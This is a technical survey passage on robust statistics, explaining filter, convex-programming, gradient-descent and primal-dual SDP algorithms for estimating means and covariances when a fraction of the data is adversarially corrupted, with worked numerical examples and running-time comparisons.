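If the top eigenvalue is small, the sample mean is a good estimate. If the eigenvalue is large, its eigenvector points to a direction in which outliers stand out, and the filter can remove some of them. For Gaussian data, the filter runs as follows.

1. Discard every point whose distance from the others is far more than √d, which no clean sample's would be.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining points, and the eigenvalue of their covariance that differs most from 1, with its eigenvector v. Call the difference λ.
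3. If λ is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), output the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise project every point on v and measure its distance from the projected mean. Look for a threshold t such that the fraction of points farther out than t + 3√(ελ) exceeds 8 exp(−t²/2), plus a small allowance that shrinks like ε/t².
5. Remove all the points beyond that distance and return to step 2.

The algorithm has to measure distances from a mean that the outliers have already shifted. The term 3√(ελ) allows for this shift, which is bounded by √(ελ).

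In the running example, λ is 99 and the slack is 3. The outliers lie 99 units from the projected mean, while nearly all the clean samples lie within 5 or 6. At t = 10, the algorithm finds that 1% of the points lie beyond distance 13, where the limit is less than 0.01%. It removes all of these points, none of which are clean samples. In the next round, the top eigenvalue is about 1.02 and the algorithm stops.

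A suitable threshold always exists when λ is large enough. If the data never exceeded the limit, few outliers could lie far out. With ε = 0.01, the limit falls below one per cent at t ≈ 3.7, so most of the outliers would have to lie within roughly that distance, and together they could add only about 0.2 to the variance along v. In general, they could add only order ε log(1/ε). If the excess variance is larger than that, the data must exceed the limit at some t. The constant in step 3 has to be big enough for this argument to work.

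Most of the points removed in a round are outliers. A Gaussian puts at most a fraction 2 exp(−t²/2) of its samples beyond distance t, counting both sides, and the limit in step 4 is four times this. Clean samples need an even smaller share of the allowance, one eighth. So when the algorithm finds more points than the limit, at least about three quarters of them must be outliers, and each round brings the dataset closer to the original clean sample. By design, the filter also removes some clean samples. In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio had already removed points along the top eigenvector, to learn linear classifiers from partly malicious data, but their cutoff was so cautious that it removed only outliers. Outliers just inside the cutoff then caused an error that grew with log d.

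Diakonikolas and colleagues added the allowance of order ε/t² to the analysis in 2017, when they reduced the number of samples the filter needs. Their original proof required the clean samples to follow the Gaussian tail closely in all directions at once, which takes polynomially more data than the problem requires. They noticed that if outliers add more than ε to the variance, then for some t roughly an ε/t² fraction of the data must lie beyond t, so it is enough for the clean samples to exceed t less often than this. With this weaker requirement, the filter needs about d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is also how many it takes to learn the mean to accuracy ε from clean data.

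### What the filter costs

Each round needs the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which the algorithm can find without computing the matrix itself. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the data matrix and then by the transpose, and repeats. Each pass takes about 2Nd steps, and O(log d) passes give a good enough approximation. Up to logarithmic factors, a round therefore takes Nd steps, the same as reading the data.

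The number of rounds is harder to control. An adversary can split its outliers among 100 perpendicular directions, at slightly different distances near 100. Each group holds 0.01 per cent of the data but raises the variance along its own direction by about 1, and together the groups shift the mean by 0.1. Each eigenvector exposes roughly one group, so the filter needs about 100 rounds.

The general bound comes from the allowance in step 4. After the first pruning, no projected distance is much larger than √d, so ε/t² is never much smaller than ε/d, and every round removes at least about that fraction of the data. Since the outliers make up a fraction ε, about d rounds are enough, up to two logarithmic factors. Those factors multiply to nearly 200 for d = 10,000. Without them, the total is about Nd² steps, or 10¹⁶ for d = 10,000 and N = 10⁸. The schoolbook method takes as many steps to compute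 the sample covariance of the same data, while the sample mean takes 10¹².

The pruning in step 1 can take longer than all the other steps combined if done carelessly. Diakonikolas and colleagues originally compared every pair of points, which takes N²d operations, or 10²⁰ here. Measuring each point's distance from the coordinatewise median is much faster and works just as well. That median may be off by a distance of about 1, but this hardly matters in a test for points much farther than 100 away.

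Lai, Rao and Vempala used the spectral inequality without iterating over single directions. After pruning, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance add up to little more than d, so at least half of them must be close to 1. The sample mean is already accurate in the subspace spanned by those eigenvectors. The algorithm keeps the sample mean there, projects the data onto the remaining subspace, and repeats. With d = 10,000, it reaches a single dimension after about 13 halvings, and the median is enough there. Each level adds error, which increases the total by a factor of about √log d, or about 3 in this case.

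### A random threshold when only the variance is bounded

Step 4 requires knowing how fast the tails of the clean distribution fall. If we know only that its variance is at most 1 in every direction, no threshold separates suspicious points from ordinary ones, because a few clean samples may lie very far out. The 2017 paper replaces the tail test with a random threshold. If the top eigenvalue is at most 9, the algorithm outputs the mean. Otherwise it finds the largest projected distance from the mean, M, draws a random number Z between 0 and 1 with probability density 2z, and removes every point whose projected distance is at least ZM.

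With this density, the filter removes a point at distance a with probability (a/M)². A point half as far out as the farthest is removed with probability 1/4, and a point a tenth as far out with probability 1/100. The expected number of removals is therefore the sum of the squared distances divided by M², and the sum of the squared distances is the variance along v times the number of points. The clean samples have variance at most about 2 along v, even after allowing for sampling error, whereas the whole dataset has variance more than 9. Clean samples therefore account for less than a quarter of the expected removals, and the algorithm requires no information about the shape of their tails.

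An unlucky draw can still remove many clean samples. To bound this risk, Diakonikolas and colleagues track the number of outliers still present plus twice the number of clean samples lost. This quantity starts at a few times εN and, in expectation, never increases from one round to the next. By Markov's inequality, it ends above six times its starting value with probability at most 1/6. Overall, the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 2/3, and its error is of order √ε, the best possible for this class. The worst-case number of rounds is higher than before, because the proof guarantees only that each round removes at least one point.

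Random removal also gives a filter that works for every row of the table. Diakonikolas and Kane score only the εN points with the largest projected distances, each by its squared distance, and remove a point with probability proportional to its score. They prove that outliers account for at least half the total score whenever the clean data are stable and the top eigenvalue is too large. The filter needs no separate tail condition, and its error is of order η. A deterministic version lowers each point's weight in proportion to its score instead of deleting points. This removes the risk of a bad draw, but it may take as many as εN rounds, whereas the random versions usually remove several points at once.

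### Finding weights by convex programming

The 2016 paper contains a second algorithm, which uses weights from the start. It gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1/((1 − ε)N), with the weights adding up to 1. The corners of this set are the ways of deleting εN samples and weighting the rest equally, the same "N choose εN" cases that an exhaustive search would have to try. Since the set is convex, an algorithm can move through its interior and need not list the corners. The goal is a set of weights for which

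Σᵢ wᵢ(Xᵢ − μ)(Xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

is close to the identity in spectral norm. These weights form a convex set too, and by the argument above the weighted mean of any of them is close to μ. Equal weights on the surviving clean samples belong to the set, so it is not empty.

The obstacle is that the definition contains μ, the unknown that the algorithm is supposed to find. A general method of convex optimisation, the ellipsoid method, can work without an explicit description of the set. It needs only a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a candidate w and either accepts it or returns a linear inequality that w violates and the right answers satisfy. Diakonikolas and colleagues build one from the spectral argument. They compute the weighted mean, the weighted covariance around that mean, and its top eigenvalue 1 + λ with eigenvector v. If λ is small the oracle accepts. Otherwise it freezes the centre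 at the current weighted mean and considers

L(u) = Σᵢ uᵢ (v · (Xᵢ − current mean))²

which is linear in the weights u. For the candidate itself, L equals 1 + λ. For the equal weights on clean samples, L is the clean variance plus the squared error of the current mean, which is at most of order ελ. That is less than 1 + λ, so the inequality L(u) < 1 + λ cuts off the candidate and keeps the clean weights.

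Both algorithms compute the same eigenvector in each round and reach the same error of order ε√log(1/ε). The filter uses the eigenvector to discard points, while the convex programme uses it to discard a region of possible weights. The convex programme needs only stability, and until the 2017 analysis it also needed fewer samples than the filter. But the ellipsoid method that solves it works in N dimensions, one for each sample. In its textbook form the method takes about N² rounds, each updating an N × N matrix, for about N⁴ steps. With N = 10⁸ that is 10³² steps, against the filter's 10¹⁶. Once the filter matched its sample requirement, the convex programme was mainly of theoretical interest.

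### Why simple reweighting does not get stuck

A more direct way to use weights is to search by gradient descent for the capped weights that minimise the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance. Each step computes one eigenvector and lowers the weights of the points farthest out along it. Although this minimisation is not convex, because the centre of the covariance moves with the weights, Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi showed that any point where the descent converges gives an accurate estimate of the mean. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt then proved that such points are nearly optimal when ε is below 1/3 but can be arbitrarily bad when ε is 1/3 or more.

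Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, account for the number 1/3. They compare the problem with a hidden one, in which the covariance is centred at the true μ. Its top eigenvalue is a convex function of the weights, although nobody can evaluate it without knowing μ. Let ε′ be the fraction of the total weight that the method may trim, which should be slightly larger than ε. If a set of weights has its mean at distance s from the mean of the best weights, its hidden objective is higher by at least about

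s²(1 − ε′)/ε′

This is the inequality between shift and variance again, now stated for the slope of the landscape. The slopes computed from the data, with the current weighted mean as centre, differ from those of the hidden objective by at most about 2s². Descent therefore makes progress as long as (1 − ε′)/ε′ is greater than 2, which means ε′ is below 1/3. At ε′ = 0.01 the ratio is 99, far above 2. In the paper's numerical experiments, all four descent methods showed the same threshold.

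The four methods reach the same statistical accuracy at different speeds. For three of them, including the multiplicative updates common in this field, the remaining optimisation error falls as the inverse fourth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The paper's new method measures the distance between two sets of weights mainly by the distance between their means. Its error falls as the inverse square root, so halving it takes four times as many steps, but each step requires solving a quadratic programme over all N weights. All four methods need only an approximate eigenvector. If it captures 90 per cent of the top eigenvalue, the proof covers trimmed fractions up to 0.32.

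If Σ is known, or is an unknown multiple of the identity, these methods also reach the best possible error for however many moments the clean distribution has, and the user need not specify that number. For a general unknown Σ, an additional error of order √(ε‖Σ‖) remains even when the clean data are Gaussian, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. With ε = 0.01 and ‖Σ‖ = 1, that is 0.1 instead of the 0.02 reached when Σ is known. The spectral test causes this loss because a variance of 1.5 along some direction is evidence of outliers only if the true variance there is known to be 1.

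## From means to covariances in 2016 and 2017, and why the first algorithms were slow

When a distribution has mean zero, its covariance matrix Σ is the mean of XXᵀ. The d² entries of XXᵀ can be written as a vector Z = X ⊗ X, whose coordinate (i, j) is XᵢXⱼ. The mean of Z is then Σ, written out in the same order. A robust estimator for means in d² dimensions therefore ought to give a robust estimator for covariances in d dimensions. The mean filter needs about D/ε² samples in D dimensions, so with D = d² it needs about d²/ε². Estimating Σ accurately in Frobenius norm also requires that many samples, even with clean data.

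The distance between two lifted vectors is the Frobenius norm of the difference between their matrices. A direction in the lifted space is a d × d matrix M of Frobenius norm 1, and the projection of Z on M is XᵀMX, a quadratic polynomial in the coordinates of X. For example, M = vvᵀ gives the squared projection (vᵀX)², and M = I/√d gives the squared length of X, divided by √d. The covariance version of the mean filter therefore searches for a quadratic polynomial whose values vary too much, instead of a line along which the data vary too much.

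Lifting also turns balanced outliers into a shift of the mean. Suppose again that d = 10,000, Σ = I and one per cent of the data lie at ±√d·v. The points X and −X have the same lifted sample, so all the outliers lift to the same point. The average of (vᵀX)² rises from 1 to about 101, and its variance rises from 2 to about a million.

### Why the filter needs the answer in advance

The mean filter checks whether the variance of the data is too large, which requires the variance of the clean data for comparison. For lifted samples, the clean variance is a fourth moment of X, which depends on the unknown Σ, so estimating Σ this way seems to require Σ itself. For example, if X₁ has variance σ², then X₁² has variance 2σ⁴. A measured variance of 8 for X₁² is therefore normal when σ² = 2 but four times too large when σ² = 1.

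For Gaussian data a classical identity, Isserlis' theorem, provides the way out. It gives every fourth moment in terms of covariances:

E[XᵢXⱼXₖXₗ] = ΣᵢⱼΣₖₗ + ΣᵢₖΣⱼₗ + ΣᵢₗΣⱼₖ

The first term on the right is the product of the means of XᵢXⱼ and XₖXₗ, so the other two make up their covariance. For a symmetric matrix M, adding these up gives

Var(XᵀMX) = 2‖Σ^(1/2) M Σ^(1/2)‖_F²

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. (An antisymmetric M gives XᵀMX = 0 for every X, so only symmetric ones matter.) The fourth moments of a Gaussian thus contain no unknowns beyond Σ itself. Cheng and colleagues state the two consequences that the algorithms use:

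- If Σ is at most I, meaning that no direction has variance above 1, the covariance of the lifted sample is at most 2I. Multiplying M by Σ^(1/2) on both sides cannot then increase its norm.
- If every eigenvalue of Σ is within τ of 1, for some τ below 1, the covariance of the lifted sample is within 6τ of 2I in spectral norm. Its eigenvalues are the products 2λᵢλⱼ, where the λ's are the eigenvalues of Σ, and (1 + τ)² is at most 1 + 3τ.

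An upper bound on Σ, meaning a matrix that is at least Σ in every direction, is enough to start. If we rescale the data by it, no quadratic polynomial of the clean data with ‖M‖_F = 1 has variance above 2. The sample covariance of the corrupted data is nearly such a bound. Outliers can raise the variance along a direction without limit, but an adversary can lower it only by deleting clean samples, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that these deletions lower it by at most a relative amount of order ε log(1/ε).

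The outliers distort the matrix used for rescaling, but a large enough distortion still exposes them, because it raises the variance of the squared coordinates by more than the inflated matrix accounts for. To see this in one coordinate, let X₁ be Gaussian with true variance 1, and suppose the outliers raise the average of X₁² to 1 + s. By the inequality between shift and variance, they add about s²/ε to the variance of X₁². If the inflated estimate were correct, that variance would be 2(1 + s)², which is higher than the true 2 by only about 4s. With ε = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the outliers add about 1, and the inflated estimate accounts for only 0.42 of it. In general, s²/ε exceeds 4s once s is larger than about 4ε.

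### The covariance filter

The filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues built on this idea works directly with quadratic polynomials. It runs as follows.

1. Compute the sample covariance Σ̂ of the remaining points and rescale each point x to y = Σ̂^(-1/2)x.
2. Remove every point whose squared length ‖y‖² is more than a constant times d log N. If there were any, return to step 1.
3. Among the polynomials p(y) = (yᵀMy − tr M)/√2, with M symmetric and of Frobenius norm 1, find the one with the largest average of p² over the data. (Here tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries of M.)
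4. If that average is at most 1 + Cε log²(1/ε), for a suitable constant C, output Σ̂ and stop.
5. Otherwise compute the median m of p over the data. Find a threshold T, at least 10 log(1/ε), such that the fraction of points with |p − m| ≥ T + 3 exceeds 3ε/(T² log² T).
6. Remove those points and return to step 1.

The rescaled data have sample covariance I, so every p in step 3 averages exactly zero over them, and the average of p² is its variance. If the data came from N(0, Σ̂), this variance would be 1 for every M. Finding the polynomial with the largest variance means finding the top eigenvector of a d² × d² matrix, the sample covariance of z = y ⊗ y over the rescaled data.

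Step 2 also solves a problem raised in the opening section, that identifying distant points requires the matrix being estimated. Since Σ̂ is at least half of Σ in every direction, a clean sample's squared length relative to Σ̂ is at most twice its squared length relative to Σ. The cutoff allows for this factor of two, so no clean sample crosses it.

In the running example, the corrupted data have variance about 101 along v. Rescaling therefore moves the outliers from ±100 to about ±9.95 along v and leaves the clean samples with a standard deviation of about 0.1 in that direction. An outlier now has squared length about 99, against about 10,000 for a clean sample, so the length test in step 2 removes nothing. The polynomial with M = vvᵀ is about 69 on every outlier and about −0.7 on every clean sample, and its mean square is 48.5 instead of 1. At T = 50, step 5 allows less than one point in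 a million beyond T, but one per cent of the data lie there. The filter therefore removes all the outliers and no clean samples.

A suitable T exists whenever step 4 does not stop the algorithm. If the data stayed within the limit at every T, the outliers could add only order ε log²(1/ε) to the variance of p, which is too little to fail the test when C is large. Clean samples exceed T with frequency at most ε/(T² log² T), a third of the limit, so at least about two thirds of the points removed in any round are outliers.

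When the algorithm does stop, the output has relative Frobenius error of order ε log(1/ε), or about 0.05 for ε = 0.01 if we leave out the constant. Let r be the error, and take M to be the direction of that error in the lifted space. The outliers must have added about r²/ε to the variance along M. The variance of the clean data there may have fallen below 2 by about 4r, by the second consequence of the identity, and the test itself tolerates an excess of order ε log²(1/ε). Passing the test therefore requires, up to constants,

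r²/ε ≤ 4r + ε log²(1/ε)

and this forces r to be at most of order ε log(1/ε). The logarithm is larger here than in the error for means, ε√log(1/ε), because quadratic polynomials of a Gaussian have heavier tails. They fall off like exp(−t) instead of exp(−t²/2), so an adversary who deletes the top ε-fraction removes more. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a later proof, for the same broad class of fast algorithms as in the case of means, as evidence that this error is the best possible up to constants.

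But constants matter a good deal in practice. Suppose the outliers lie at ±5 along v, still with ε = 0.01. They raise the variance along v by 24 per cent. After rescaling, p is about 14 on these points, but the smallest threshold that step 5 allows is 46, so the filter as written can't remove them. Diakonikolas and colleagues report in their 2017 paper that a naive implementation often removed no outliers at all, so they tuned the thresholds for their experiments.

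When the mean is also unknown, the algorithm makes two passes. It first applies the covariance filter to differences of paired samples, which have mean zero, to get an estimate Σ̂ of the covariance. It then uses Σ̂ to rescale the original data, so that the clean samples follow a Gaussian with identity covariance up to a total variation distance of order ε log(1/ε). The mean filter can treat this discrepancy as extra corruption. The total variation distance between the true and estimated Gaussians is then of order ε log^(3/2)(1/ε), or about 0.1 for ε = 0.01. Estimating Σ first also avoids the error of order √ε in the mean that, as described at the end of the previous section, results from an unknown Σ.

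### The convex programme for covariances

The 2016 paper also extends its convex programme to covariances. The target set is now the capped weights whose weighted covariance has small relative Frobenius error. This definition again depends on the unknown Σ, so the separation oracle uses the current weighted covariance in its place. It rescales the data by this covariance and looks for a matrix M for which the weighted average of (yᵀMy)² differs from 2 by more than order ε log²(1/ε). If it finds one, it returns an inequality that the current weights violate and the equal weights on clean samples satisfy.

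The oracle has to treat the direction M = I/√d separately. When Σ = I, the average of (yᵀMy)² along this direction is d + 2, where the d comes from the mean of the lifted sample and only the 2 is variance. For d = 1,000, the oracle would have to detect a small change in a quantity of 1,002. It therefore searches only matrices of trace zero, on which the mean contributes nothing. For the remaining direction, it checks whether the total squared length of any group of at most 2εN samples is too large or too small.

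The ellipsoid method returns only approximate weights, so a weight that should be zero may come out as a tiny positive number, and a very distant outlier with such a weight would still ruin the estimate. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore run the programme once and trim the smallest weights, which gives a matrix within a factor of two of Σ in every direction. They then discard the points that are too long relative to this matrix and run the programme again. The error is the same as the filter's, but the running time is prohibitive. With N = d², the ellipsoid method's N⁴ steps become d⁸, or 10²⁴ for d = 1,000.

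### From d³ samples to d²

The first analysis of the covariance filter required about d³/ε² samples, d times as many as the problem requires. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 10¹³ samples, which would fill 80 petabytes at eight bytes per number. The d²/ε² samples that the problem requires would fill 80 terabytes.

As with means, the excess came from defining good data too strictly. The 2016 definition required the values of all quadratic polynomials simultaneously to follow the tail of a Gaussian closely.

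In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues extended their looser tail condition for means to quadratic polynomials. At T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the final form of the condition, ε/(T² log² T), allows clean samples to exceed T with a frequency of about 3 in ten million, far above the true Gaussian probability, which is below one in ten trillion. For large T the new condition is about as strict as the old one, but random data still satisfy it easily because the Gaussian probability is so small.

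With this change the filter needs d²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and its error is still of order ε log(1/ε). Since d²/ε² samples are necessary even without an adversary, this essentially settled the statistical question for Frobenius error.

### Halving the dimension

Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, use the same lifting but do not use the Gaussian identity to sharpen the test. Their algorithm pairs the samples to remove the mean, writes each XXᵀ as a vector in d² dimensions, and applies their recursive mean estimator to these vectors. As described earlier, that estimator keeps the ordinary mean in the low-variance half of the space and repeats the procedure in the other half. For lifted samples, it prunes by finding a rough centre one coordinate at a time and discarding the points outside the smallest ball around that centre that holds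 nearly all the data. In the last dimension, it averages the points in the shortest interval that holds nearly all of them, instead of taking the median. For d = 1,000, the lifted space has a million dimensions, and about 20 halvings reduce it to one.

The guarantee is weaker than the filter's in two respects. Even in the low-variance half, a moderate excess of variance goes undetected if the clean variances are themselves unknown and unequal. The bound on the hidden shift contains the difference between the largest and smallest clean variances, which vanishes only when the clean covariance is a multiple of the identity. For lifted samples it does not vanish, and the error becomes

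‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_F ≤ O(√(ε log d)) · ‖Σ‖

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, √(ε log d) is about 0.26, against 0.05 for the filter, again without constants.

The more serious weakness is that the bound is on plain Frobenius error, so it guarantees little about the small variances when κ is large. This affects independent component analysis, which recovers independent signals from linear mixtures of them and begins by rescaling the data. Lai and colleagues show that rescaling by their estimate leaves a relative spectral error of up to order κ√(ε log d). For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is below 1 only when κ is less than about 4. The plain error does less damage in principal component analysis, which depends only on the directions of large variance. As an approximation to Σ, the best rank-k approximation of their estimate has Frobenius error at most order √(ε log d)·‖Σ‖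 larger than that of the best rank-k approximation of Σ itself.

In exchange, the method applies to many more distributions. It covers any linear transformation of a distribution whose coordinates are independent in groups of eight, as long as the distribution has bounded eighth moments and no projection has a nearly constant square. The Gaussian filter relies on the fact that the square of a Gaussian coordinate with variance 1 has variance 2. If the coordinate is uniform on an interval instead, its square has variance 0.8. An adversary who controls one per cent of the data could raise this to 2, the value for a Gaussian, and shift the estimated variance of that coordinate by about 0.11. Without knowing the fourth moments, an algorithm cannot rule out shifts of order √ε.

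The same paper contains a simpler procedure that estimates only the largest eigenvalue of Σ. It finds the direction of greatest variance in the data and compares that variance with a robust one-dimensional estimate in the same direction, such as one based on quantiles. If the two differ too much, it removes the points farthest out in that direction and repeats. This avoids the circularity because each comparison uses only one direction. For Gaussian data, the estimate has relative error at most of order ε log(d/ε), but the analysis requires about d³/ε² samples.

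### Counting the steps

When N is about d², computing the sample covariance with the matrix multiplication algorithms known in 2019 takes d^3.26 steps, ignoring constants, logarithms and ε.

The limit in step 5 bounds the number of rounds the filter needs. After the length test, no polynomial can exceed about d log N on any point, so T is never larger than that. Each round therefore reduces the number of misplaced points (outliers still present plus clean samples lost) by at least about ε/(d log N)² of the data. Since the total starts at no more than 2ε, the filter needs at most about d² rounds, times a factor of log² N. This is analogous to the d rounds for means, because the lifted space has about d²/2 perpendicular directions. Each round must at least read the data, which takes Nd steps, or d³ when N = d². The product is d⁵, or N²d, which is the figure Cheng and colleagues give for the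 filter.

That figure understates the filter's running time. To find the worst polynomial, the algorithm starts from some M, computes yᵀMy for all N points, and averages the matrices yyᵀ with those values as weights to obtain the next M. One pass takes about as many steps as computing the sample covariance, which is d⁴ by the schoolbook method and d^3.26 by fast multiplication. Over d² rounds, the total is d⁶ or d^5.26.

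The recursive method instead uses few rounds, but each is very slow. It needs half of all the eigenvectors, so it must decompose the whole d² × d² covariance matrix of the lifted samples. This takes about (d²)^ω = d^(2ω) steps, or d^4.74 with ω = 2.37. Each later level halves the dimension of the lifted samples, which divides the number of steps by about five, so all the levels together take only about a quarter more steps than the first. Storing the matrix is also an obstacle, because it has d⁴ entries. For d = 1,000, that is 10¹² numbers, or eight terabytes.

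| Method | Rounds | Steps per round | Total | Steps for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 1 | d^3.26 | d^3.26 | 10^9.8 |
| Recursive halving | about 2 log₂ d, of shrinking size | d^4.74 in the first | d^4.74 | 10^14.2 |
| Covariance filter | up to d² | at least d³ | at least d⁵ | 10^15 |

At a billion steps per second, these totals come to about six seconds for the estimate that ignores outliers, two days for the recursive method and twelve days for the filter. The recursive method is nearly 30,000 times as slow as the estimate that ignores outliers, and the filter is more than 100,000 times as slow. Both ratios grow with the dimension, and at d = 10,000 the filter is about nine million times as slow.

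Reducing the number of rounds would not by itself make these algorithms as fast as computing the sample covariance. There are N lifted samples with d² coordinates each, so writing them down takes d⁴ steps. For d = 1,000 that is 10¹² steps, about 170 times as many as the sample covariance needs. Cheng and colleagues got below d⁴ steps in 2019 by never writing out the lifted vectors.

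## The primal-dual method of 2018 and 2019

The 2016 filter can need as many rounds as there are dimensions. The convex programme from the same paper is slower still, because its constraints contain the unknown mean μ, so solving it requires the ellipsoid method. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) replaced the unknown mean with a guess ν. For a fixed ν, finding the best weights is a convex problem that special solvers handle in little more time than it takes to read the data. If the guess is bad, the solution also gives the direction in which to move it. The algorithm is as accurate as the filter and takes Õ(Nd)/poly(ε) steps, where poly(ε) is a fixed power of ε, compared with about Nd² for the filter.

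The covariance algorithm that followed in 2019 runs this method on lifted samples, and most of its ideas are easier to see for means.

### Two optimisation problems around a guess

Suppose the clean samples have mean μ, covariance I and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The average of (X − ν)(X − ν)ᵀ over the clean distribution is

I + (ν − μ)(ν − μ)ᵀ

and its top eigenvalue is 1 + r², where r is the distance from ν to μ. A correct guess gives the smallest possible value, 1. Since outliers distort this average, the algorithm looks for weights that suppress them. It uses the same capped weights wᵢ as the 2016 programme. The primal problem is to choose w so as to

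minimise the largest eigenvalue of Σᵢ wᵢ(Xᵢ − ν)(Xᵢ − ν)ᵀ.

This is a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The sum is linear in w because ν is now a fixed vector, so the problem is convex.

Like every SDP, this one has a partner, its dual. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A is the maximum of tr(MA) over all matrices M that have trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues. Such an M amounts to a set of perpendicular directions with shares that add up to 1, and tr(MA) is the average of A over those directions, weighted by the shares. The primal problem is therefore a minimum over w of a maximum over M, and in this case swapping the two does not change the value. If we fix M first, each sample has a score (Xᵢ − ν)ᵀM(Xᵢ − ν), and the best weights put the full allowance on the samples with the lowest scores. The dual problem is then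 to choose M so as to

maximise the average of the smallest (1 − ε) fraction of the scores.

Any permitted w gives an upper bound on the common optimum, and any permitted M gives a lower bound. Two choices show that the optimum is close to 1 + r². Equal weights on the surviving clean samples give a value of at most about 1 + r². The lower bound uses M = yyᵀ, where y is the unit vector along the line from μ to ν. The scores are then squared distances from ν along that line. Even if we drop the highest scores, most clean samples remain, and their average score is still about 1 + r². The errors in both bounds are of order ε log(1/ε) + r·ε√log(1/ε). So the optimum measures how far the guess ν is from μ, even though μ is unknown.

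In the earlier example with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, outliers along the all-ones direction moved the coordinatewise median by 1.3. If the algorithm starts from that median, as Cheng and colleagues propose, the optimum is about 1 + 1.3² ≈ 2.7.

### When to stop and where to move

If the algorithm finds weights whose value is at most 1 + Cε log(1/ε), for a suitable constant C, it outputs the weighted mean of the samples and stops. Along any direction, the weighted average of squared distances from ν equals the variance around the weighted mean plus the squared distance between that mean and ν, so the variance is also at most 1 + Cε log(1/ε). As in the filter, outliers that add so little variance can shift the mean by at most order ε√log(1/ε).

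This argument holds for any guess ν, even one much less accurate than the final answer. The test can pass once r is of order √(ε log(1/ε)), which is 0.21 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. The weighted mean then has an error of about 0.02.

If no weights pass the test, the optimum is well above 1 and the algorithm uses the dual solution M. Its value is at least about 1 + 0.85r², allowing for approximate solving. That value is an average over the lowest scores, so the average score of the surviving clean samples can't be smaller. But the clean samples have covariance close to I, so their average score is close to

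tr(M) + (ν − μ)ᵀM(ν − μ).

Since tr(M) = 1, the last term must be at least about 0.75r² and can be at most r². It equals r² only if M is the projection onto the direction of the line through ν and μ. So M must be close to that projection, and Cheng and colleagues prove that the top eigenvector of M makes an angle of at most about 35 degrees with the line.

The algorithm estimates r from the optimum, to within about eight per cent, and moves ν by that distance along the eigenvector. With an angle of 35 degrees and the exact r, the new distance to μ would be 0.61r. The error in r adds at most 0.08r, so the distance shrinks to at most three quarters of what it was. Because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, the step could also go the wrong way, so the algorithm solves the SDP at both candidate points and keeps the one with the smaller optimum. The wrong candidate is more than 1.8r from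 μ, so its optimum is much larger.

The coordinatewise median starts at a distance of order ε√d, so O(log d) moves are enough. In 10,000 dimensions, reducing the distance from 1.3 to 0.21 takes seven moves at the guaranteed rate. In 100 million dimensions, the starting distance would be 130 and the number of moves 23. The filter's bound grows by a factor of 10,000 over the same increase in dimension.

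The filter needed about 100 rounds when the adversary split its outliers among 100 perpendicular directions. Here a single SDP handles all 100 groups. Each group adds about 1 to the variance along its own direction, so to bring every eigenvalue below 1.05, the weights must cut each group to about a twentieth of its original weight. The running time depends on how long the solver takes to find such weights.

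The same loop works if we know only that the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction. The optimum is then about r² instead of 1 + r² when ν is far from μ, and the algorithm stops once it finds weights whose value is below a constant. With about (d log d)/ε samples, the weighted mean has error of order √ε. Since clean samples may now be very far from the mean, the algorithm first computes the coordinatewise median of half the data. In the other half, it replaces every point farther than order √(d/ε) from that median with the median. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that cutoff is about 1,000.

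### Packing and covering

The speed comes from a special class of SDPs. A packing SDP takes matrices A₁, …, A_N with no negative eigenvalues, and its goal is to

maximise x₁ + … + x_N subject to xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ xᵢAᵢ ≤ I,

where the last condition means that no eigenvalue of the sum exceeds 1. Every direction has capacity 1, and the task is to fit in as much total weight as possible. The dual is a covering SDP, which is to find the matrix Y of smallest trace, with no negative eigenvalues, such that tr(AᵢY) ≥ 1 for every i.

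According to *Using Optimization to Obtain a Width-Independent, Parallel, Simpler, and Faster Positive SDP* (2015), Luby and Nisan found the first fast solver for the version with linear constraints in 1993, and Jain and Yao extended it to matrices in 2011. The number of iterations in these solvers does not depend on the width, which is roughly the size of the largest Aᵢ. This matters for data with outliers, because a single point far from ν can have a very large matrix.

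The primal problem fixes the total weight at 1 and minimises an eigenvalue. To turn it into a packing problem, Cheng and colleagues fix the eigenvalue at 1/ρ, for some number ρ, and maximise the total weight. The matrix Aᵢ has two blocks on its diagonal:

- ρ(Xᵢ − ν)(Xᵢ − ν)ᵀ, which keeps the top eigenvalue of the weighted sum at or below 1/ρ;
- an N × N block with (1 − ε)N in position (i, i) and zeros elsewhere, which keeps wᵢ at or below 1/((1 − ε)N).

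The largest total weight never increases with ρ, and it equals 1 when 1/ρ is the optimum of the original problem. A binary search over about log(d/ε) values therefore finds a suitable ρ.

The solver they use, by Peng, Tangwongsan and Zhang, starts with small weights and increases them step by step. In each iteration it forms

Ψ = Σᵢ xᵢAᵢ and W = exp(Ψ)/tr(exp(Ψ)).

The exponential of a symmetric matrix has the same eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue λ becomes e^λ. W is therefore concentrated on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and is spread among them when there are several. The solver then computes tr(AᵢW) for every sample and raises the weights of the samples with small values. An outlier far out along any of these eigenvectors has a large value, so its weight is not raised. One iteration can therefore act against outliers in many directions, whereas a filter round uses a single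 eigenvector. After order log²N/ε³ iterations, the weights give the primal solution and the average of the W's gives the dual solution.

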